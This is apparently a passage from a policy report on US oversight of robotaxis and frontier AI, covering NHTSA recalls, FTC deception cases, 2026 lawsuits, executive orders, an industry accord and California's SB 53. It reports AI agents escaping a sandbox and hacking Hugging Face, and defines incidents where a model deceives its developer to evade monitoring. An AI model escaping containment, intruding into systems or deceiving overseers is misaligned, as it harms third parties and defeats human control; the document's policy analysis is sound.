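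Before the third amendment, NHTSA announced that it would propose a rule to make the order more permanent by writing it into regulation. The rule might also have required companies to report fleet sizes and miles driven, according to Honigman's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*. In 2026 NHTSA instead sought to extend the existing order for three years. Most of the 14 comments it received supported an extension, including Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*. Many of them asked for changes, but NHTSA made none.

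### Cruise, Tesla and Waymo

The case of Cruise, GM's robotaxi company, showed what the reporting order could do. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her underneath it. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging.

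In November 2023 Cruise recalled all 950 of its vehicles to change how the software behaved after a crash. Its false reports led to further penalties. In a consent order announced on 30 September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, produce a plan for better reporting, meet the agency every quarter, and disclose its mileage, software updates and traffic violations for at least two years. Six weeks later it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine under a deal that deferred prosecution.

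The $1.5 million penalty was about 1 percent of the statutory maximum, and trivial beside the more than $10 billion GM had spent on Cruise. California's suspension of Cruise's driverless permit, three weeks after the crash, hurt the company far more because it took the cars off the road. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The penalty established that leaving the worst part of a crash out of a report is an offence in itself, which NHTSA could prove without showing that the software was defective.

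Tesla's Autopilot case was slower. NHTSA opened it in August 2021, after 11 crashes in which Teslas using driver assistance had hit vehicles or people at emergency scenes. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States, and sent an update with more warnings to keep drivers attentive. Tesla did not accept NHTSA's analysis but agreed to the recall.

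NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 after finding at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. On the same day it disclosed a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. It knew of 20 crashes in cars that had received the update, and was concerned that drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. That inquiry was still open in autumn 2025, four years after the original investigation began.

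NHTSA can learn little from a count of twenty crashes among 2 million cars unless it also knows how far the cars drove with Autopilot on. The count was also incomplete, because Tesla couldn't report crashes it didn't know about. Its cars mostly sent crash data when an airbag or similar device went off, and NHTSA noted that airbags deploy in only 18 percent of crashes reported to the police.

Waymo has had an easier time with recalls, partly because it owns its fleet and can update every car itself.

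| Recall | Vehicles | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Misjudged the path of a pickup being towed at an angle; two robotaxis hit the same truck within minutes |
| June 2024 | 672 | Hit a telephone pole |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit chains, gates and similar barriers |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove past stopped school buses |

Hawkins (2026), in *After 3,900 Waymo Recalls, The US Suggests Removing Brake Requirements For Robotaxis*, put the figure higher still. These figures count vehicles, and one software mistake puts every car that runs the software under recall. The figures therefore grow with the fleet and are a poor measure of whether Waymo's driving is getting worse.

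Waymo had finished installing the fix for barriers by the end of December 2024, more than four months before the recall, so the recall mainly put the fault and the remedy on the public record. Waymo had also updated its software before the school bus recall, in November 2025, but the school district in Austin, Texas, whose buses carry cameras, recorded further violations after the update. That recall required Waymo to repair the fault, and the district's cameras provided a check that did not depend on the company.

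### Whether recalls make roads safer

Mashaw and Harfst conclude that recalls have "no demonstrable systemic effect on motor vehicle safety", even though in recent years NHTSA had recalled more vehicles than Americans bought new. They describe NHTSA's role in a recall as helping buyers enforce a warranty.

That conclusion is plausible for ordinary cars. When NHTSA studied a large sample of crashes from 2005 to 2007, it assigned the critical reason to the vehicle in about 2 percent of them and to the driver in 94 percent. Even perfect recalls could therefore prevent few crashes, and owners leave roughly a quarter of recalled cars unrepaired. But a recall with no visible effect on national statistics can still save people whose airbags would have killed them.

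Neither limit applies to a robotaxi. The software is the driver, so a recall can correct the driving mistakes that cause most crashes, and an update reaches the whole fleet within days. The finding may therefore not hold for automated vehicles, though nobody has shown that software recalls do better. With driver assistance, human error remains a problem, and Tesla's update depended on changing drivers' behaviour.

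Recalls also leave other companies free to make the same mistake. Reporting orders are stronger here, since reports from every company can show which faults are common enough to need a rule. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the administration was responding to mishaps by developing requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road. The same month, the Transportation Department pressed developers to stop their vehicles getting in the way of police, fire engines and ambulances, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. According to the Office of Management and Budget's listing, the planned rulemaking on driving performance would look for objective, repeatable tests and measures that predict and track safety.

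The crash data are not yet good enough to set such measures. NHTSA warns that companies have sometimes classified driver assistance as automated driving, and the reverse. Without mileage figures, crash counts can't show whether a company with 300 crashes is safer than one with 30. Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep the written account of a crash confidential, and outsiders need that account to learn what the software did. Investigators can use the data to find suspicious patterns, but not to compare companies.

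NHTSA's leadership does not consider after-the-fact action enough. NHTSA (2026) told Congress in March that its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, had stressed that the agency must lead on new technology and not wait for problems to occur.

### When breaking a promise breaks the law

A voluntary commitment carries no penalty of its own, but a public commitment is also a claim to customers, and the FTC can act if that claim is false. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive" practices in commerce. Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1983, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably, on a point that matters to their choices. The FTC presumes that a company's express claims matter, and it need not prove that anyone meant to deceive.

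In the best-known broken-promise case, the FTC alleged in 2011 that Facebook had told users they could keep information private and then repeatedly let others see it. Facebook settled, paid no fine, and accepted a consent order, a settlement with the force of law. The order barred it from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required a privacy programme, with outside audits every two years for 20 years. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaching the order.

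The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ended its main way of recovering consumers' money directly through the courts. The first case therefore mostly puts a company's promise into an enforceable order. After that, outside assessors check the company, and it can be fined more than $50,000 for each breach. The company can't end the order on its own, but the FTC can. In December 2025 the commission set aside a year-old order against Rytr, an AI writing service, saying that it burdened AI innovation.

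Deception law makes AI developers' safety promises more reliable, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to make them fewer and vaguer. Suppose a developer announces that it tests every model for dangerous abilities before release, then skips the tests on one. The FTC would have a plausible case against it, but a rival that never tests and never promised to would have deceived nobody. The first company could also protect itself by withdrawing the promise before the next release, or by writing that it "aims to" test.

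### The 2026 inquiries and lawsuits

The FTC is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported the inquiry on 30 September, amid scrutiny of security incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic had not previously disclosed, and the FTC soon confirmed it. On 14 October the FTC sent both companies formal demands for documents, as first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026).

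Each demand runs to more than 50 pages, according to a source cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing material and documents on privacy policies, which suggests the FTC wants to compare what the companies told the public with what happened. The source also said the FTC planned to send demands to outside AI organisations and make executives testify. Later in October, Axios reported that the FTC had begun demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. Such demands are compulsory but are not accusations of wrongdoing. It is not publicly known which statements, if any, the FTC doubts.

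In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California's frontier AI law did not require OpenAI to report the incident, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. By contrast, a robotaxi company must report a collision to NHTSA within five days if a vehicle is towed.

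Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI to publish the agents' activity records and commit $100 million, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. The company did not go to court at first. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit law group, filed the first suit on 29 September. It is a suit by one organisation, though it is sometimes grouped with the class actions against OpenAI.

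Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) sets out the legal theory behind the suit. California's computer crime statute forbids knowingly entering a system, or causing someone else to enter it, without permission. OpenAI could answer that its agents did this on their own. The nonprofit relies on a California law, in force since 1 January 2026, that bars anyone who developed or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Barring that defence does not by itself prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. This may be why the complaint also alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok without proper safeguards, as Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reported. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

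California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, followed with a lawsuit on 16 November. The state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance by testing models without enough containment, and of misleading the public about its testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). The second claim is a state version of the FTC's. The state wants a court order, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 per violation. The total could be large, depending on how a judge counts violations. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.

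The complaint also shows that an investigator can learn things from a company through a subpoena, but that the company can still hold information back. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, but according to the complaint, the company answered the subpoena mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents.

Customers can also sue over broken promises. In September two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of many, alleging that outside contractors read millions of chats and that OpenAI had misled them about privacy (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). Customers don't need an agency's approval to sue, so a change of government does not stop these suits. But plaintiffs must show that they were injured, which is far easier for someone whose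 chats a stranger read than for someone worried about a catastrophe that has not happened.

### The fairness objection

OpenAI said California's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab faces. Businesses have long made this complaint about what they call regulation by enforcement, in which an agency that has never written down what it requires picks one company, declares its conduct unlawful, and expects the rest of the industry to change its conduct to match. Competitors get no chance to comment on the settlement that becomes their standard. The company may have settled only because a trial would cost more, so the standard may rest on a legal theory no judge has accepted.

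Courts have given the objection some support. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order that required LabMD, a medical laboratory, to keep its data reasonably secure, because the order did not say what the company had to do. If an agency can't describe a duty precisely enough to enforce it, it has a weak case for punishing a firm that fails to meet it.

The usual reply is that the general ban was already in force. In 2015 another appeals court let the FTC sue the hotel group Wyndham over poor data security, holding that the company needed fair notice only that its conduct might break the statute, not a list of required precautions. The Supreme Court had gone further in 1947, allowing agencies to make policy case by case when they lack the experience to justify "rigidifying" a tentative judgment into a rule. Agencies dealing with AI in 2026 are in much the same position. Singling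 out a company is also hard to avoid, since an agency has to start with one, and a company that has had a public incident is an obvious choice.

The strength of the reply depends on the charge. It is strongest for deception, because the company wrote the promise itself and can hardly claim that it had no notice of it. It is also strong for Cruise, which was under an order listing exactly what to report. It is weakest for a claim like public nuisance, where a court would decide after the event how securely a developer should have contained its agents, even though no regulator had told developers beforehand.

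## US federal oversight of AI: pledges, voluntary review and emergency powers

OpenAI could object to California's suit on the grounds that no regulator had told developers how to contain their agents. That is largely true at the federal level, where no agency has issued a binding safety rule for frontier AI models. Two administrations with opposite views on AI regulation have relied mainly on promises from the companies, and the one serious attempt at a rule never got past the proposal stage. The government took its strongest step against an AI developer in June 2026, when it used an export control law to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

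### The 2023 commitments and the Seoul pledge

In July 2023 the Biden White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find flaws (red-teaming), to share information about risks with governments and each other, and to reward people who reported weaknesses. They also promised to protect their unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it. The other commitments were to label AI-generated images and sound, report publicly on what models can and can't do, research social risks, and work on problems such as cancer detection.

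The July pledges applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so they did not cover a new model that only matched GPT-4. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best one. The companies intended to keep the pledges until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Chinese, Korean and French ones, made a more specific promise. Each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, setting thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable. The company would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds.

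This pledge called for each company to publish a framework by a set date, so anyone could check who had kept it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all done so by the Paris summit. Elon Musk's xAI had published only a draft, which it finished that August, and several other signatories had published nothing. But each company chose its own thresholds and could change them. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

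### Scoring the 2023 promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues checked whether companies had kept the earlier set of promises. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and scored all 16 companies on every one. A company earned a point if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers did not count leaks, press reports or outside analysis.

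The average score was 53 percent, or 52 percent in a longer version of the paper. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, equivalent to 25 of 30 indicators, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, equivalent to four. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, had the six highest scores, all at least 60 percent.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent and 11 companies at zero. This commitment had three indicators, covering cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI together earned all eight of the points awarded, out of a possible 48 across all companies. Even these five documented only about half of what they had promised on this commitment.

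A low score shows that a company published little, though it may have done more. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and they have good reasons not to describe how they watch for spies among their staff. Some zeros mean less than others. The promise to protect model weights covered only unreleased ones, and Meta was giving away the weights of its main models. Several signatories did little model development, and Wang and colleagues concede that the commitment suited them badly. Apple had been a signatory for only five months.

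High scores have problems too. Each point relies on the company's own unverified account, and the scores can't show that the commitments changed anything, because some companies were already testing their models this way before they signed. The EPA's 33/50 programme had the same problem, because 40 percent of the reductions it counted came before it began. The study does measure accountability well. Nearly a year and a half after the first companies signed, an outsider who read everything the signatories had published could confirm about half of what they had promised.

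Wang and colleagues blame the design of the pledges, because the White House obtained public promises but set up no way to monitor them. They recommend that future commitments name a specific goal, state what evidence would show it had been met, and require a report after a fixed period such as six months. The carmakers' braking pledge had all three features.

### The reporting rule that stayed a proposal

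President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence, to require developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. After a pilot survey, the Commerce Department proposed a rule on 11 September 2024 that would have required quarterly reports from any company that was training such a model, planned to train one, or had a very large computing cluster. The reports would have covered the company's training plans, its protection of model weights and the results of its red-team tests. The department expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies.

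The rule would have given an agency the right to ask companies for information, which the 2023 commitments did not, but it would not have required anyone to make a model safer. Its penalties were modest for companies of this size. Under the Defense Production Act, someone who wilfully refuses to provide information faces a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, 131 days after the proposal appeared. The revocation did not cancel the proposal, because the department had based it on the statute. But the department never issued a final rule, and companies have no duty to follow a proposal. Under *State Farm* an agency must justify repealing a rule, but it can let a proposal lapse by doing nothing, as Claybrook's successors did at NHTSA after 1981. Biden's 2023 voluntary commitments, which had no legal force, remained in place.

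NHTSA issued its crash reporting order in 2021 without a comment period, and the next administration loosened it somewhat but kept it in force. The Commerce Department never issued a comparable order for AI. Such an order would have been in place under Biden, though it might not have survived the change of president, because the new White House was much more hostile to his AI policy than to crash reporting.

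### Executive Order 14409

For the next year and a half the federal government tested models only when companies let it, under agreements like those Anthropic and OpenAI had signed with its AI testing body in August 2024. By spring 2026 the Trump administration was drafting something more formal, because new models had become good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. An early draft reportedly gave the government up to 90 days to review a model, according to TechTarget. Trump cancelled the signing event on 21 May because he did not like the text. He told reporters he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China, PBS reported. On 2 June he signed a version with a 30-day review window.

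The order gives the review two stages. First, agencies including the Treasury, the Defense Department and the National Security Agency (NSA) must develop classified tests for advanced cyber abilities and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model", according to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. A developer may then ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies. The NSA's director decides after consulting other officials, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

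If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, specifies that the 30 days come before the company releases the model to "trusted partners", outsiders who get it early. The developer may work with the government to choose these partners. The public may therefore wait much longer than 30 days for the model. The government must protect the developer's secrets while it has access.

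Victoria Espinel, who heads the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, welcomed the "voluntary and phased approach". The order also includes measures to strengthen the government's own cyber defences and prosecute misuse of AI, many of them due within 30 to 60 days, according to Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026).

Keeping the tests secret stops developers from training their models to pass them, but it also means that a developer can't work out for itself whether its model is covered, and outsiders can't judge whether the threshold is sensible. Federal car safety standards, by contrast, are public. The AI tests also measure only cyber abilities, so a model that was unremarkable at hacking but dangerously helpful to someone making a pathogen would not be covered.

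On paper, the review is weak on all four questions. Companies do not have to take part, and the order sets no penalty for staying out. The government can check only what a company submits. The section that creates the framework may not be read to authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement, as quoted by Taft.

That clause limits only one section of the order. It does not affect the government's powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

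### The export-control order

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic was able to restore them on 1 July. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model, and OpenAI agreed.

Export law is a powerful tool because Congress removed most of the procedure that slows other agencies. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the department's decisions from notice and comment and from the usual court review of agency action. A single violation can bring a civil fine of $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and a wilful one can bring prison. All four questions therefore have clear answers for this order. It bound Anthropic, the department could penalise a breach heavily, the company could not opt out, and anyone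 could easily check compliance by seeing whether the models were available.

The order applied to two products from one company, and its effect ended when the department allowed them back. It did not create a written duty that other developers could follow.

Lawfare, a national security law site, argued in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) that the result is a licensing system in practice. Older research and case law strongly support this argument. Parrillo found that firms follow advice they could legally ignore when an agency controls something they can't do without, or can punish them severely enough to threaten their business. An AI developer that has seen a rival lose its best products for 19 days has both reasons to submit its next model for "voluntary" review. In *Appalachian Power*, the D.C. Circuit struck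 down an EPA guidance document that was binding "for all practical purposes" despite a disclaimer much like the one in Trump's order.

"Licensing" may be too strong a word. One forced withdrawal and one request are thin evidence of a system, and the government may have had concerns specific to those models. The argument would be much easier to judge if a developer released a covered model without review and everyone could see whether the government reacted, but developers have little reason to do this.

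Companies would in some ways be better off under an ordinary licensing system. The FDA publishes what a drug application must contain, sets target dates for its decisions and must give reasons for a refusal, which the company can challenge in court. An AI developer has none of these protections. Five months after the June order, the administration was still withholding details of how the review works, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). The public also gets less from the review than it would from licensing, because outsiders cannot tell whether the reviews are strict, lax or influenced by a company's standing with the White House.

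### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

By September, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed that models had reached systems outside their test environments. Anthropic had reported four such cases. On 29 September Trump met the heads of leading AI companies at the White House and signed a two-page accord with six of them: Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, xAI's Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. One page holds the signatures, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), and that day he ordered federal agencies to use it too.

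The accord, headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", lists four layers of control:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. The monitoring covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company makes sure that models do not hack into systems or reach them in unintended ways.
2. **An internal check.** A separate team in the company confirms that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
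3. **An outside audit.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. **Board oversight.** An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to update standards as models improve. The accord says only that the companies "should" set up the four layers, but it ends by declaring each company "committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it. It adds that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the fullest account of the wording.

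Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). The phrase "morally binding" adds no legal force, since a voluntary commitment already carries a moral obligation. Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced any means of enforcing the accord. Asked about policing, Trump said it was very hard for an outsider to get into such complex models, and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. He did not mention the FTC, which sent Anthropic and OpenAI its demands for documents two weeks later.

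The accord's supporters see it as a reasonable beginning. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, though his title, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), continues with a warning about unanswered questions. Zuckerberg told reporters that it was a start and not the only thing the companies would ever do. The accord also fits the administration's general approach. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance described that approach the same day as working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

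The structure is sensible, and banks and listed companies have long used it. Managers run controls, a separate team checks them, an outsider checks them again, and a board committee hears from all three. The structure also addresses a real weakness. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. An internal team that could report directly to independent directors might have made those concerns harder to ignore.

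Critics object that the whole system relies on internal oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harms.

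The weakest part is probably the outside audit, because its value depends on what the auditor may see and publish. None of the four layers requires a company to publish the findings, and each company chooses its own auditor. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence from its October assessment because METR had negotiated the right to disclose it. A less stubborn auditor, or one that needed the contract, might have kept quiet.

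By the measures that separated the braking pledge from the chemical industry's code, the accord looks more like the code. It has no numerical target or deadline. Its coverage is narrower than in 2023, since Microsoft and Amazon signed then but are not among the six. There is also little threat of a binding rule, because the president who would have to sign any law opposes one.

The accord could still have a legal consequence that its drafters may not have intended. According to the text, the four layers will give customers and the public confidence in the technology. That sounds very much like a claim to consumers, so a signatory that falsely told the public it had an independent auditor could face a deception case from the FTC or a state attorney general. Such a case would punish the company for the false statement rather than for the missing audit.

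Since then, the government has mostly acted separately from the accord. On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The accord gives this group no role in checking the companies' promises.

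| Instrument | Does it bind? | Can anyone check? | Who can penalise? | Can the firm withdraw or rewrite it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 commitments | No | Only from what companies publish | Nobody, unless a public claim is false | Yes |
| Seoul commitments | No | Yes, whether a framework exists; hardly at all whether the company follows it | Nobody, unless a public claim is false | Yes, including its own thresholds |
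| 2024 reporting proposal | No, because it never became final | The Commerce Department could have demanded answers | Courts could have imposed small fines or prison | No, but the government could drop it, and did |
| Executive Order 14409 | No | The government, for models a company submits | Nobody, under the order itself | Yes, at some risk |
| June 2026 export-control order | Yes, one company | Yes, easily | The Commerce Department, heavily | No |
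| Joint Commitment | No | An auditor the company chooses | Nobody, unless a public claim is false | Yes |

### An industry regulator on the FINRA model

One way to strengthen voluntary pledges is to back them with law. Some people have proposed an industry-funded AI standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private organisation funded by its members' fees. It writes detailed rules, inspects firms, and can fine or expel them.

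FINRA works because federal law backs it. Almost any broker that deals with the public has to belong, so a firm that dislikes the rules can't resign and keep trading. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its punishments. The chemical industry's association had no such legal backing for its code. An AI body with compulsory membership and a government agency above it could satisfy all four questions. Without them, it would have an office but no more power over companies than the Joint Commitment has.

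A private body like FINRA suits a fast-moving technology partly because it need not follow the federal pay scale, so it could compete for people who understand the newest models. It can also change its rules faster than a federal agency can. The SEC generally has 45 days to decide on a FINRA proposal after publishing it for comment, and can take no more than 240. If AI training becomes six times as efficient each year, a compute threshold would be off by a factor of about three after 240 days, and about seven after the 401 days that Cato found typical for a major federal rule.

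The main difficulty in copying FINRA for frontier AI is the small number of firms. FINRA has more than 3,000 members, so it can expel one without much effect on its budget or on investors. A frontier AI body might have six to ten, with a few providing most of its funding and experts. Those companies would write the rules for each other and for newcomers, who might well find them expensive to follow. A government agency with strong staff of its own could guard against this, but the government would then have to hire the experts it had hoped to do without.

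The courts have also begun to consider how much power a private regulator may hold. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit held, in a preliminary ruling, that FINRA probably could not expel the brokerage Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private AI regulator that could pull a model from the market without prior government review would face the same challenge. Congress would have to create such a body in any case, because neither an executive order nor an agreement among companies can make membership compulsory.

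### Bills in Congress

Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier models. In December 2024 a bipartisan House task force published a report with 89 recommendations on AI. According to Duball, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters on the day of the September 2026 accord that technological advances and "elusive" consensus had "rendered obsolete" the report's principles and proposed laws. None of these had become law in the 21 months since the report. Johnson described the pacing problem accurately, but Congress could have acted on some of the recommendations while they were still current.

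The pending bills differ most over who has to act first. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers to put any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations through an Energy Department evaluation programme before deploying it. A company that deployed without complying would owe at least $1 million a day. The requirement would be an enforceable obligation by any of the four tests. The threshold is its weak point, because Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less computing than that.

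Anthropic has been circulating its own draft AI safety bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic has promised to rewrite that wording.

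The burden of proof in that draft matters a great deal. A court blocked OSHA's 1983 emergency asbestos standard because the agency's estimate of lives saved was too uncertain, even though the evidence on asbestos was far better than any evidence about a model released last week. A government that had to prove imminent catastrophe would probably either lose in court or wait until the harm had begun. It might also keep using export controls, which require no such proof, unless the law ruled them out.

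The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026 by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) that some of those traits already describe products on sale. A ban defined by traits would not become outdated the way compute thresholds do, but it needs a test for each trait. The agency would have to develop those tests while developers waited to learn whether their models were legal.

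All of these bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Casar has named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

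## Laws that bind AI companies to their own safety plans

Congress has passed no law on frontier AI safety, but California, New York and Illinois have, and the European Union's AI Act has many similar requirements. All of these laws rely on safety frameworks, the kind of document that 16 companies promised in Seoul to publish. They require each company to write a plan for assessing and limiting severe risks, follow it, and report when something goes badly wrong, rather than having the legislature decide which models are safe.

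Under ordinary deception law, a developer that skips a promised safety test breaks the law only if it misled people. If the promise is in a framework covered by one of these laws, skipping the test is itself a violation, and the state doesn't have to show that the developer misled any customer. The law firm Akerman compares this approach to US securities law, which requires companies to disclose information and leaves investors to judge it.

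A company can also update its plan without waiting for a new bill. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three state laws and calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Its publisher, the American Enterprise Institute, is a think tank that generally favours light regulation. Ziosi calls this approach "trust but verify" because companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions and the government checks what they report.

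### California's SB 53, clause by clause

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines two groups of developers. A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that is already becoming outdated. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Only large developers need a safety framework. If a start-up that had raised billions but sold almost nothing trained a frontier model, the law would require it only to disclose some basic facts at release, report incidents and be honest about its risks.

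A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The words "comply with" turn the old promise into a duty. The framework must address catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

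The law lists ten topics the framework must cover, including the thresholds at which the company considers a model's abilities dangerous, the precautions it then takes, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using models inside the company. The company decides what its policy on each topic will be. On outside testing, for example, it must describe how it approaches "using third parties" to assess risk. A company that wrote "we consult outside experts where we consider it useful" would arguably have complied.

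When a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow its framework. Outsiders can then compare the plan with what the company says it did. This duty applies only to released models. For models it uses internally, a large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

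Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event qualify:

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
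4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

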